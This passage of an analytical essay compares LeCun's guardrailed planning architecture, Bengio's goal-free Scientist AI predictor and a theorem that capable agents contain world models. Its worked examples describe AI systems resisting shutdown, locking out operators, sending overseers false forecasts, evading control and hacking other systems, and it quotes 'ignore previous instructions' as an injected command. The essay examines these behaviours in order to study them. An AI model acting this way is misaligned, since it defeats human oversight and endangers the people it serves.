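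LeCun's method, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts that instead of every pixel, because most details are unpredictable and irrelevant. The system would work at several levels. To get from New York University to Paris, it would plan to reach an airport at the top level, to find a taxi at the next, and how to get down to the street at a lower one. Each level has its own guardrails. When the outcome is uncertain, the planner can consider a range of possibilities and prepare for the average or the worst.

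The full design is still a long-term vision, but LeCun's group has working parts of it. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) reports, from an interview in Davos, that these include systems that learned from unlabelled video and show a high prediction error when they see a physically impossible event, such as a ball stopping in mid-air. His slides also present robots that plan with such models. None of this tests whether the guardrails would hold in a system as capable as a person.

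### One world model with two costs

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam before a storm. It can keep them closed, open them halfway or open them fully. Opening them makes room in the reservoir for the rain but wastes water that could have generated electricity. The action model makes these predictions:

| Action | Homes flooded | Electricity lost (megawatt-hours) |
| --- | --- | --- |
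| Keep gates closed | 40 | 0 |
| Open halfway | 10 | 300 |
| Open fully | 0 | 800 |

A planner that minimizes the number of flooded homes opens the gates fully, while one that minimizes lost electricity keeps them closed, even though both use the same action model. The second planner predicts the 40 flooded homes as accurately as the first, but its objective doesn't depend on them. A more accurate action model would make it better at saving electricity but no more likely to prevent the flooding.

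A system thus uses its action model to predict outcomes and its cost function to choose among them. A probe for the predicted number of flooded homes would give the same reading for both systems.

If we add a guardrail that penalizes the second system by *w* for each flooded home, its total penalty becomes the electricity lost plus *w* times the number of flooded homes.

| *w* | Closed | Halfway | Fully open | Choice |
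| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 200 | 350 | 800 | Closed |
| 20 | 800 | 500 | 800 | Halfway |
| 100 | 4,000 | 1,300 | 800 | Fully open |

With *w* at 5, the system has a guardrail against flooding, but it is too weak to change anything, and the system still floods 40 homes. If its builders instead forbade any plan that might flood a home, the system would have no permitted action in a real storm, because every plan would carry some small chance of flooding one. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

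Guardrails also depend on the predictions. If the action model wrongly predicts that no homes will flood with the gates closed, keeping them closed adds nothing to the predicted cost, however large *w* is. This case fits LeCun's remark at Brown that it "might be dangerous" to act without being able to predict the consequences, since a system can't deliberately avoid a flood it doesn't foresee. But it also limits his claim that the design is safe by construction, because the construction guarantees only that the plan has a low predicted cost, and such a plan can still flood homes if the prediction is wrong.

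### What LeCun means by safe by design

Some of the guardrails LeCun suggests are broad, such as empathy and subservience to humans. Others are simple rules, such as not swinging an arm around when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he compares them to the instincts and drives of animals. He gave these examples in reply to Hinton, who wants AI to have something like a mother's instinct to protect us. LeCun regarded Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own.

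One of the two kinds of rule is much harder to write than the other. An engineer can measure the distance between a knife and the nearest person and penalize the planner for getting too close, but nobody knows how to measure subservience. Literal obedience is not a reliable measure, because a system that does exactly what it is told can still ruin the person giving the orders.

LeCun concedes at least part of this. He told Thompson that his architecture would be safe by construction because the system could do nothing except fulfil its objective within the guardrails, but added that designing objectives and guardrails that don't lead to dangerous behaviour was "not a solved problem", though not infeasible. He said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner was to blow up.

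LeCun pointed out that jetliners are so safe because engineers have spent decades making them reliable. His design has no such record, so the figure can only be a forecast of how well the engineering will go. Thompson objected that governments regulate aviation far more strictly than AI. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots do not because they pose little risk of major harm. That answers the objection for cars and hospitals, but leaves open who would test the guardrails of a general-purpose planner before anyone used it.

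### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun has a more general reason for thinking that intelligent machines won't try to take over. In a Scientific American article he co-wrote, he argued that people overestimate the threat because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He argued that intelligence doesn't create that drive any more than horns do. A ram may use its horns to fight for rank, but the horns don't make it want rank.

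LeCun often points to people who work for somebody less intelligent. He said in Davos that politicians and professors have staff who are smarter than they are, and he expects our relationship with AI to be similar. In a discussion with Manyika about a future in which AI systems are better than us at research, LeCun insists that "we will still be their boss" and tell them what to work on.

The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system can seek power as a means to some other goal without any drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued about this with LeCun in a Facebook thread in 2019, likes to say that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it when it's dead. Foreseeing that no coffee will arrive if somebody switches it off is enough to make the robot resist, even if it has no fear of death.

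The two dam systems show how this could happen. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the human operators will overrule the system and set the gates halfway. For the system that minimises flooding, the expected loss rises from zero to 0.2 × 10 = 2 flooded homes. For the one that minimises lost electricity, without a guardrail, it rises from zero to 0.2 × 300 = 60 megawatt-hours. If each system can lock the operators' controls first, doing so brings its expected loss back to zero, so both would lock out the operators even though their objectives favour opposite gate settings.

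LeCun is right that greater intelligence doesn't by itself add a term for power to a system's objective, and neither dam system has one. But the coffee robot has no such term either, so his point doesn't rebut Russell's argument. The comparison with staff is also inconclusive, because a politician's advisers have consciences, careers and a fear of prison, and none of them could take over the country alone.

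However, instrumental convergence happens only under some conditions. The dam systems would lock out the operators only if their action model covered people as well as water, they had access to the controls, and locking the controls carried no penalty. LeCun would add such a penalty as a guardrail. If the penalty were 1,000, the electricity system would accept the expected loss of 60 megawatt-hours instead of locking the controls. But if it could also send the operators a false weather forecast that cut their chance of stepping in to 1%, its expected loss would be only 3 megawatt-hours, and no guardrail would apply. Its builders would have to anticipate this move and any others like it.

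The first condition offers less protection in LeCun's plan than in a real dam. His slides list possible subjects for world models, from quantum fields up to individuals and societies, and he asks whether JEPA could provide causal models of any complex system. A system that could predict how individuals and societies respond to its actions would meet much of Carlsmith's premise about awareness.

### Byrnes's objection: the cost module is the hard part

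In 2022 LeCun set out his architecture in a long paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Steven Byrnes works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, for systems with brain-like designs. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argued that the system's safety depends entirely on a part that LeCun's paper covers in a few sentences.

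The fixed part is the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a cost module with two pieces, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost computes the system's immediate "discomfort" as a single number, and its builders hard-wire it so that training cannot alter it. The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost's future values. LeCun's paper suggests that the intrinsic cost could include equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity, along with social drives such as enjoying people's company and praise, and disliking their pain.

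Byrnes thinks the first group works against human control. If a robot wants to avoid "hunger", meaning a low battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. It might sweet-talk its owners or find a way not to need anyone's permission. A curious robot has a reason to escape from people who don't give it anything interesting to do. Removing these drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be essential for learning and because a useful goal like designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive. Treating the robot kindly wouldn't be enough either, because sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, and kindness doesn't make them kind in return.

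The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but LeCun gives no code for them, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. People could watch video from the robot's cameras and rate from 1 to 10 how much it is interacting with humans, how joyful they are, how much they are praising it and so on. The builders could train a network to predict these ratings, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin until they thank it deliriously for more. This robot could get perfect scores, because it has company, joy and praise, and nobody is in pain. He doesn't claim that a robot would do exactly this, but he thinks some failure of this kind is likely.

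Two networks have to generalise correctly to avoid such failures. The frozen one has to rate situations unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to judge plans unlike any the system has tried. Ordinary networks also make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but here the planner searches for the lowest cost, so it tends to find them. Suppose one plan in every 100,000 is terrible but the cost module wrongly gives it a cost near zero. Someone who tested a few hundred random plans would probably never notice. A planner that searched a million would find about ten such plans and rank them at the top.

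Hard-wiring the intrinsic cost protects it from tampering and drift, but it also preserves any mistake in it. It may also cause the cost module to misinterpret its input. A commenter pointed out that the module probably takes the world model's abstract description as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this description keeps changing as the system learns, and he didn't see how a fixed module could keep interpreting it correctly.

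### Could a modified design work?

The same commenter thought that LeCun's architecture might be made safe with changes. Separate networks could translate the predicted states into readable text, so that overseers could inspect a plan before the system carries it out. The world model could learn very slowly, with its higher levels hardly changing over five years, so that the cost module and human understanding could keep up. Another component could track how much of a plan's appeal comes from concern for people and how much from gaining power or resources, and make the system reconsider the plan when the balance looks unusual. The commenter admitted that this component could also fail, and that the system might tamper with it.

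Readable plans seem the most promising of these ideas because LeCun's design keeps the world model and the critic as separate parts with known jobs. Byrnes regards this as an advantage, even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside each part, since in an ordinary language model nobody knows in advance where to look for a goal. An overseer of the dam could in principle read "40 homes flooded" in the prediction before the system acts on a plan to keep the gates closed, but the translation would have to be accurate and somebody would have to read it in time. The slow world model has an obvious drawback, since LeCun defines intelligence as fast adaptation to new situations.

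Byrnes also considers penalizing the system for any plan that looks unfamiliar. He sees some promise in this, but the obvious versions would also stop the system from making discoveries. He has not shown, and does not claim, that a safe cost module is impossible. He thinks some set of drives can probably produce kindness, because most people are kind at least some of the time, but he says it may also take a human childhood.

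The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to do this work. LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets and cars, which engineers improved gradually rather than "solved" in advance. He expects to build machines at the level of a rat or a cat before any at the level of a person, which would leave time to improve the guardrails. Byrnes compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species. If its designers had only a vague idea of how to make it care about people, he would want them to stop all other work until they had a better one. Otherwise, researchers could discover, and perhaps publish, how to build capable machines that don't care about people before anyone knows how to build ones that do.

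LeCun's method works if early failures are small and resemble later ones. Engineers would learn a lot about collisions from a rat-level robot that bumps into people. They would learn much less about deception, because a machine that can't model its overseers can't try to deceive them, so tests of its guardrails against deception would never find a failure. LeCun therefore has the stronger argument about physical accidents, such as those involving kitchen knives, but Byrnes has the stronger one about the guardrails that matter most for catastrophe.

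### Whether his three claims fit together

In one interview in Davos, LeCun called agents built on language models "a recipe for disaster" and also dismissed the risk of extinction. These views are consistent because the danger he sees in today's agents is accidents.

The supposed harmlessness of language models does not support LeCun's claim that the new systems will be safe. If language models are harmless because they cannot foresee consequences or plan, a system that can do both lacks that protection. Its safety has to come entirely from its objectives, its guardrails and whatever limits people place on its access to the outside world. LeCun admitted in 2025 that nobody had solved the problem of designing the objectives and guardrails. He can consistently predict that engineers will solve it in time, but for now "safe by design" is only a goal of the project.

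His remarks about controlling language models are harder to reconcile. In his 2024 slides, he called them uncontrollable and demanded safety "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning here means further training on examples of good answers. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, quotes him rejecting Bengio's proposal for AI without goals on the grounds that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely emulate people. Yet in Seoul he reassured his audience that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Perhaps he means that fine-tuning works for common requests and fails for rare ones, as he says of language models' answers in general. Fine-tuning would then be weak protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare requests where it fails.

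He also told Forlini that the agents that hacked Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, a task and the lack of an effective rule against hacking were enough to lead the agents to break into another company's systems, even without a will of their own. A planner that can only fulfil its objective could fail in the same way wherever its builders had left out a guardrail.

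## Bengio's design: a world model without goals

Yoshua Bengio also wants to build AI around a good world model, but unlike LeCun, he considers catastrophe a serious prospect. In April 2026 he told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he could not accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies. For years he had assumed that dangerous AI was too far off to worry about, but he changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. He has since founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation. In *Introducing LawZero*, he explains that he was responding to evidence that leading models deceive, cheat and try to preserve themselves.

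Bengio wants to build a world model that only answers questions and has no objectives, unlike LeCun's design, which gives a world model fixed objectives to pursue.

### Theories and answers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this system "Scientist AI" and divide it into two parts. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. The inference machine takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y* and returns the probability that *Y* is correct. It should not pick a favourite theory, but average over all of them:

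*P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*T* | *D*) · *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*),

where *D* is the data and the sum runs over every theory *T*. A theory's weight, *P*(*T* | *D*), depends on how well it predicted the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write it down halves its weight.

Suppose two theories explain how a new drug works. The first is two bits shorter, which makes it four times as likely before the trial, but the trial data are twice as likely under the second. Their weights are therefore 2/3 and 1/3. If the first theory predicts serious harm in 3% of patients and the second in 60%, the inference machine should output 2/3 × 3% + 1/3 × 60% = 22%. A system that used only the more probable theory would output 3%, and a hospital relying on it might approve the drug. No computer can list every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average.

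This world model is much richer than the representation of the board inside Othello-GPT. Its theories cover causes and effects, which makes it an action model. In the ideal case it is also coherent, because every answer comes from the same weighted set of theories. A good enough version would include knowledge of power, deception and its own overseers. Carlsmith lists that kind of knowledge among the things that make an AI system dangerous.

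### Three components of agency

LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), explains why they expect the system to be safe anyway. It breaks agency into three components, each a matter of degree.

| Component | Meaning | Plan for Scientist AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affordances | The actions open to a system | Limit them to giving probabilities |
| Goal-directedness | Preferring some outcomes and acting to bring them about | Remove it as far as possible |
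| Intelligence | Acquiring knowledge and reasoning with it | Raise it |

A weighing scale has almost no affordances because it can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but the bar for goal-directedness can be very low. A network trained to estimate the probability of cancer from a scan has no preference, but it acquires one if its developers count a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. Nobody would call that network a threat, so the degree of goal-directedness matters as well as its presence.

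In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three components to pose the dangers they describe. If so, removing one would prevent most ways of losing control, but they restrict two as a precaution. The overview claims only that removing any one substantially reduces the risk.

The system can only output probabilities, but people will act on them, so this limit on its affordances offers less protection than it seems to. If a government asked it every morning how likely an enemy attack was, a single high estimate could lead that government to start a war. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a question-answering system can influence the world through its users, so the design's safety depends mainly on keeping the system free of goals.

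Bengio and his colleagues think goals get into today's AI in two ways. Language models learn to imitate people, who have goals. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which encourages flattery and perhaps deception. The design is meant to avoid both.

### "Someone said X" and "X is true"

If the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, a language model trained on them would tend to generate the same claim. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to prevent this by rewriting the training data, which they call "contextualization". A page about the flat Earth becomes a record that a certain source made this claim on a certain date, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are still stated as plain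 facts.

The network then learns to explain the records. For each record that somebody claimed *X*, the possible causes considered in training must include "*X* is true", along with others such as the writer's motives. If *X* would also explain many measurements and independent reports, its probability should rise. Users ask their questions in the factual form, so the answers should reflect what the evidence supports rather than what people would say. The rewriting may also help against attackers who hide commands in documents, because the network receives "ignore previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote those words.

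Most text outside science and mathematics consists of claims whose truth nobody has recorded, so the network might learn that "*X* is true" means "respected sources would say *X*". Wherever respected sources are right, the two meanings give the same answers, so training would not reveal the mistake. Bengio and colleagues reply that the wrong meaning would conflict with measurements, paraphrases and other claims in the data. They present this as an assumption that needs testing.

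Researchers call the general problem of getting a system to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the design doesn't have to solve this problem fully. He says the system may withhold something it knows, but people can trust it when it expresses high confidence. That conclusion depends on the same assumption about what "true" comes to mean.

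### A forecast that changes the outcome

The other part of the plan is consequence invariance, which means training never rewards or penalises the system for the effects of its answers. The clearest example of why this matters is a forecast that influences what it predicts.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 30%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it is 30% or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. A published forecast of either 10% or 99% would therefore be accurate.

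Suppose the developers train the forecaster on outcomes. They publish its estimate, then penalise it by the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and survival as 0. For an accurate forecast *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. Training would push the system towards announcing 99% and ruining the bank, because a bank in the middle of a run is easier to predict. This would happen even though nobody gave the system a goal of harming banks, and its forecasts would be very accurate.

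A consequence-invariant procedure avoids this by training the forecaster on a fixed set of past records. The forecaster can still learn that forecasts have effects, and the developers can ask it about each possible announcement:

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 99% |

The evidence determines each of these answers, so the forecaster has nothing to choose. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast *q* that remains correct after publication:

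*q* = *Q*(*Y* | *X*, do(publish *q*)),

where *Q* is the forecaster's answer and "do" marks an action rather than an observation. Both 10% and 99% satisfy the equation, and the scaffold can have a rule to choose the one that leads to less harm.

As a second check, a guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm, *p*, with and without publication. It converts each probability to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and blocks an answer that would raise the log-odds by more than a set amount. Publishing 99% would raise the log-odds of failure from −2.2 to 4.6, so the guardrail would block it under any reasonable limit. Publishing 10% would leave them at −2.2.

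The system as a whole therefore favors the survival of banks, but that preference is in rules that people wrote and can inspect, not in the network that contains the knowledge about banks.

Consequence invariance restricts the developers as well. If they trained ten forecasters and kept the one whose published forecasts had turned out best, they would bring back the feedback they had removed. They may include the outcomes in a later training set as ordinary records, but they may not use them to choose between forecasters. Commercial developers would find this rule hard to follow, because customers judge forecasters by their record. Fornasiere and colleagues also say that ensuring accurate answers to questions of the form "what if you published *q*?" is an open problem.

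Bengio and colleagues' formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures were equally likely beforehand and can be exchanged without changing the past, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them alike. In their example, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor publishes a chance of "up", and any value between 25% and 75% comes true. A predictor with the goal of getting the counter to 10 would publish 75% when the counter is below 10 and 25% when it is above. But exchanging up and down leaves the futures equally likely, so an invariant predictor must give "down" the same chance at −5 as it gives "up" at 5, and therefore can't steer the counter to 10 from every position.

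Bengio and colleagues point out that it could still steer the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The definition therefore rules out many goals but not all. They also say it would be difficult to check from the outside whether a training procedure has the property.

### The main result and what it assumes

A perfect predictor would give exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports, but real training produces an imperfect one. The July paper's main theorem limits the chance that its errors make it dangerous. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of some specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with never answering. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

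probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

All the networks that training could start from, each with random settings, can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If no group has more than one dangerous network per billion, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

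The proof takes a few lines. The dangerous share is at most *C* × *R* in each group, so the average across groups is also at most *C* × *R*. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" given the assumption about *C*. The design's safety depends on whether *C* and *R* are both actually small.

For *R*, they argue that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Their example is a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot gradually damage 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make them all. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

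However, independence is a poor assumption here, because a network with one blind spot, such as a failure to recognise emotional dependence, could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. If one network in a million had that blind spot, *R* would be at least one in a million for this harm. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem in technical terms: their estimate of rarity can fail badly if harmful errors lie along directions in which networks vary easily without losing much accuracy.

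They expect *C* to be small because a consequence-invariant procedure contains no signal that points towards harm. Training might still favour dangerous networks indirectly, if whatever makes a network accurate also tends to make it dangerous. Anyone who believes a sufficiently capable predictor will naturally develop goals is in effect claiming that *C* is large. The theorem makes this disagreement precise but does not settle it, and nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice.

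Bengio and colleagues offer a fallback argument for readers who reject the assumption about *C*. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the ideal one, and the guarded system is then as safe as the ideal predictor would be. The argument does not address how dangerous the predictor might be before then. It also assumes that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to serious harm.

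The guarantee also does not cover misuse of the predictor, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, hostile queries, rigged training data, several predictors interacting, or agents built on top of one. Its test for harm depends on what the data support, so a hazard that the data don't reveal would not count. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

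### Turning a predictor into an agent

One objection is that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent. In the dam example, a short program could query the predictor for the electricity each gate setting would waste, choose the setting that wastes least, and include the result in the next query. The predictor would be unchanged and its answers still truthful, but the program and predictor together would be a planner that would flood 40 homes.

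Bengio and colleagues conceded this in 2025 and noted that a user could even do it by accident. Their main technical safeguard is a second copy of the predictor, which estimates the harm from each question or answer and refuses the dangerous ones. Fornasiere and colleagues would also restrict access, so that the public could ask only factual questions and none about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make LSD. These measures work only while somebody trustworthy controls the system. Bengio told Wiblin that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. The 2025 paper also calls for laws and treaties.

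Bengio himself now wants to build agents from the predictor. He told Wiblin that companies want agents, and that an honest predictor can estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Those estimates can then determine what the system does. He said that a modified form of training would give such an agent the same kind of guarantee, using much the same mathematics.

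The July paper contains no such guarantee, and LawZero's announcement lists agents among its current research. Extending the argument to agents looks difficult because the theorem concerns errors that line up by accident, whereas an agent's search for the best action tends to select for errors, as Byrnes warned about LeCun's cost module. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that planning with an overconfident model finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model. Averaging over many theories should reduce this problem, since one mistaken theory can no longer make an action look safe by itself, but it would not help with a hazard that all the leading theories miss.

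### Whether goals could develop during training

Critics also worry that a goal could arise inside the predictor even if no one builds a loop around it. For instance, a network that has to predict how schemers behave might develop an internal process that pursues its own schemes.

The 2025 paper replies that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan. The paper adds that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda, and just 10 extra bits would cut the theory's weight by a factor of 1,024. Computing power spent on planning for that agenda would also be unavailable for making accurate predictions.

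None of these is conclusive. A system doesn't need memory if it works out the same plan afresh each time, and Bengio and colleagues admit that it might infer its situation from the wording of a question. The penalty for extra bits applies to the theories in the world model, but a goal could instead form in the settings of the network that approximates the answers. In the July paper, they consider a hidden process of this kind and argue that it would either show up in the system's explanations for its answers or have to make coordinated errors, which would reduce accuracy. In the second case, the reply depends on the claim that *R* and *C* are small.

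### Experiments and money

The July paper proposes experiments but reports none. Researchers could ask the same question in the "true" and "someone said" forms, or in different languages, and check whether the answers differ as they should. They could also search for dangerous predictors among networks of similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, though the claim could still be false if they found none.

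In 2025 Bengio and colleagues cited work in which neural networks learned to generate weighted sets of causal theories, but only in narrow fields where the theories are short. LawZero's *Research* page features an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The models could identify the sentence on which researchers had disturbed their activations, often with perfect accuracy. This may be relevant to whether a system can notice that it is in training, but it does not test Scientist AI.

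Testing the full design at the scale of the leading models would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, or arrive in time to matter. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models as guardrails. The mathematical argument does not cover these guardrails, because it assumes a network trained from scratch. LeCun's objection that language models merely emulate people also applies more to the guardrails than to the full design, which aims to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

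### Where Bengio locates the danger

Bengio accepts most of the argument for catastrophic AI risk but still wants to build a better world model. In terms of Carlsmith's premises, Bengio's predictor would score high on awareness but have no goals that could conflict with ours. A system can contain a world model without being an agent, even if every capable agent must contain one. Bengio thinks the danger comes from training systems to imitate people or to bring about outcomes, including human approval.

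On this view, finding a map or a board inside a network reveals little about risk unless one also knows how the network was trained. The same knowledge of people that could make a Scientist AI a better guardrail could also help an approval-seeking chatbot lie more convincingly. Developers can improve the world model without increasing the danger from the predictor itself if the assumptions about *R* and *C* hold. Otherwise, a better world model would make any unintended goal in the predictor more dangerous.

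However, an honest predictor would not stop people from using it to take power, and might well help them. Bengio told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to dominate the world is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

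## The theorem that capable agents must contain world models

Bengio wants to build a world model that is not an agent. The reverse, a generally capable agent without a world model, may be impossible. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its actions affect its environment. The theorem does not show the converse, that a network with a world model is probably an agent with goals.

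In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so a machine can behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses. Engineers have since trained "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without a separate component for predicting results, and some handle a wide range of tasks. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to know whether model-free training could lead to human-level AI without the difficult work of learning a world model.

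### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with probability *P*ₛₛ′(*a*). These probabilities never change, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

A basic goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Researchers can chain these goals into a sequence and give the agent a choice of sequences. A sequence's depth is the number of goals in it. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A competent robot chooses the second option if the repairs are likely to fail.

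The agent does not have to be perfect. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 0.75 × 80% = 60% of the time. It has to meet that standard for every goal of depth *n* or less. The theorem states that, for *n* > 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate *P̂*ₛₛ′(*a*) of each probability such that

|*P̂*ₛₛ′(*a*) − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)| ≤ √[2*P*ₛₛ′(*a*)(1 − *P*ₛₛ′(*a*)) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

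When δ is small and *n* is large, the error scales as *O*(δ/√*n*) + *O*(1/*n*).

Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9) needs goals about ten times as deep to get the same guarantee.

The guarantee is weak for rare events, which is a serious limitation for anyone relying on the agent's knowledge to prevent disasters. Suppose an action causes an accident once in 10,000 tries, and the agent is perfect at goals that involve 1,000 tries. The bound on the error is then about 0.0003, three times the probability of the accident, so the theorem does not rule out that the agent treats accidents as impossible.

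### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof describes a procedure for recovering the probabilities without looking inside the agent. Suppose a delivery robot opens a stiff door on 30% of its pushes, and a researcher wants to find out whether it knows this. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- beep, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open at most *k* times
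- flash a light, then push the door on ten separate occasions and have it open more than *k* times.

The beep and the flash don't affect the door, but the robot's first action shows which outcome it predicts. The researcher repeats the question with increasing values of *k*.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Better first action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Flash |
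| 2 | 38% | 62% | Flash |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Beep |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Beep |

A perfect robot switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 3. The paper's algorithm subtracts a half from *k* and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10 = 25%. Ten pushes correspond to a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 pushes, the guaranteed maximum error falls to 1.4 points.

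A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet as long as it is at least half as good as the better one. It could therefore switch at 2, 3 or 4, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and result recovers all the probabilities, which are all an action model needs to contain.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the information needed to predict the environment exists in the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The theorem does not show that the agent has a separate component for making predictions, or that it uses predictions to plan. A giant table that listed the right action for every history and goal would contain this information too. Li and colleagues would not say that such a table contains a model, for the same reason they reject the tic-tac-toe table. The information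 may emerge only from the agent's choices across many different goals, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe will find anything.

### An experiment on agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for the least experienced agents with the shallowest goals, and 0.031 for the most experienced agents with the deepest goals.

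Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked. Doing well on average seems to be enough, at least in an environment this small. The procedure may have recovered nearly everything the best agents had learned. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a 20% chance from 100 trials is typically off by about 3 percentage points, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience.

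However, these agents already had an explicit world model and planned with it. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment shows that the agents' choices can reveal a world model. It does not test the more surprising claim that agents built without a world model acquire one anyway, which the paper supports only with its proof.

### Two earlier theorems

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator keeps some part of the world steady, as a thermostat does. According to Richens and colleagues, this influential theorem shows much less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed pattern of responses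 as a model. But a heater that always runs at full power also has a fixed pattern of responses, without modeling anything. Li and colleagues see little relevance to neural networks, because the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in the real world.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a stronger result in 2024 about agents that keep doing well when the environment changes. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains the intuition that an agent able to control an outcome despite many kinds of disturbance must have learned the causes of that outcome, the causes of those causes, and so on.

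An agent needs more knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to pursue new goals in the same one. It may know that a room's temperature and the thermometer reading rise together without knowing which causes the other. That knowledge is enough for any goal in the room as long as nothing interferes with the thermometer. If somebody holds a match under the thermometer, the agent needs to know that a high reading doesn't warm the room.

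### The implication runs one way

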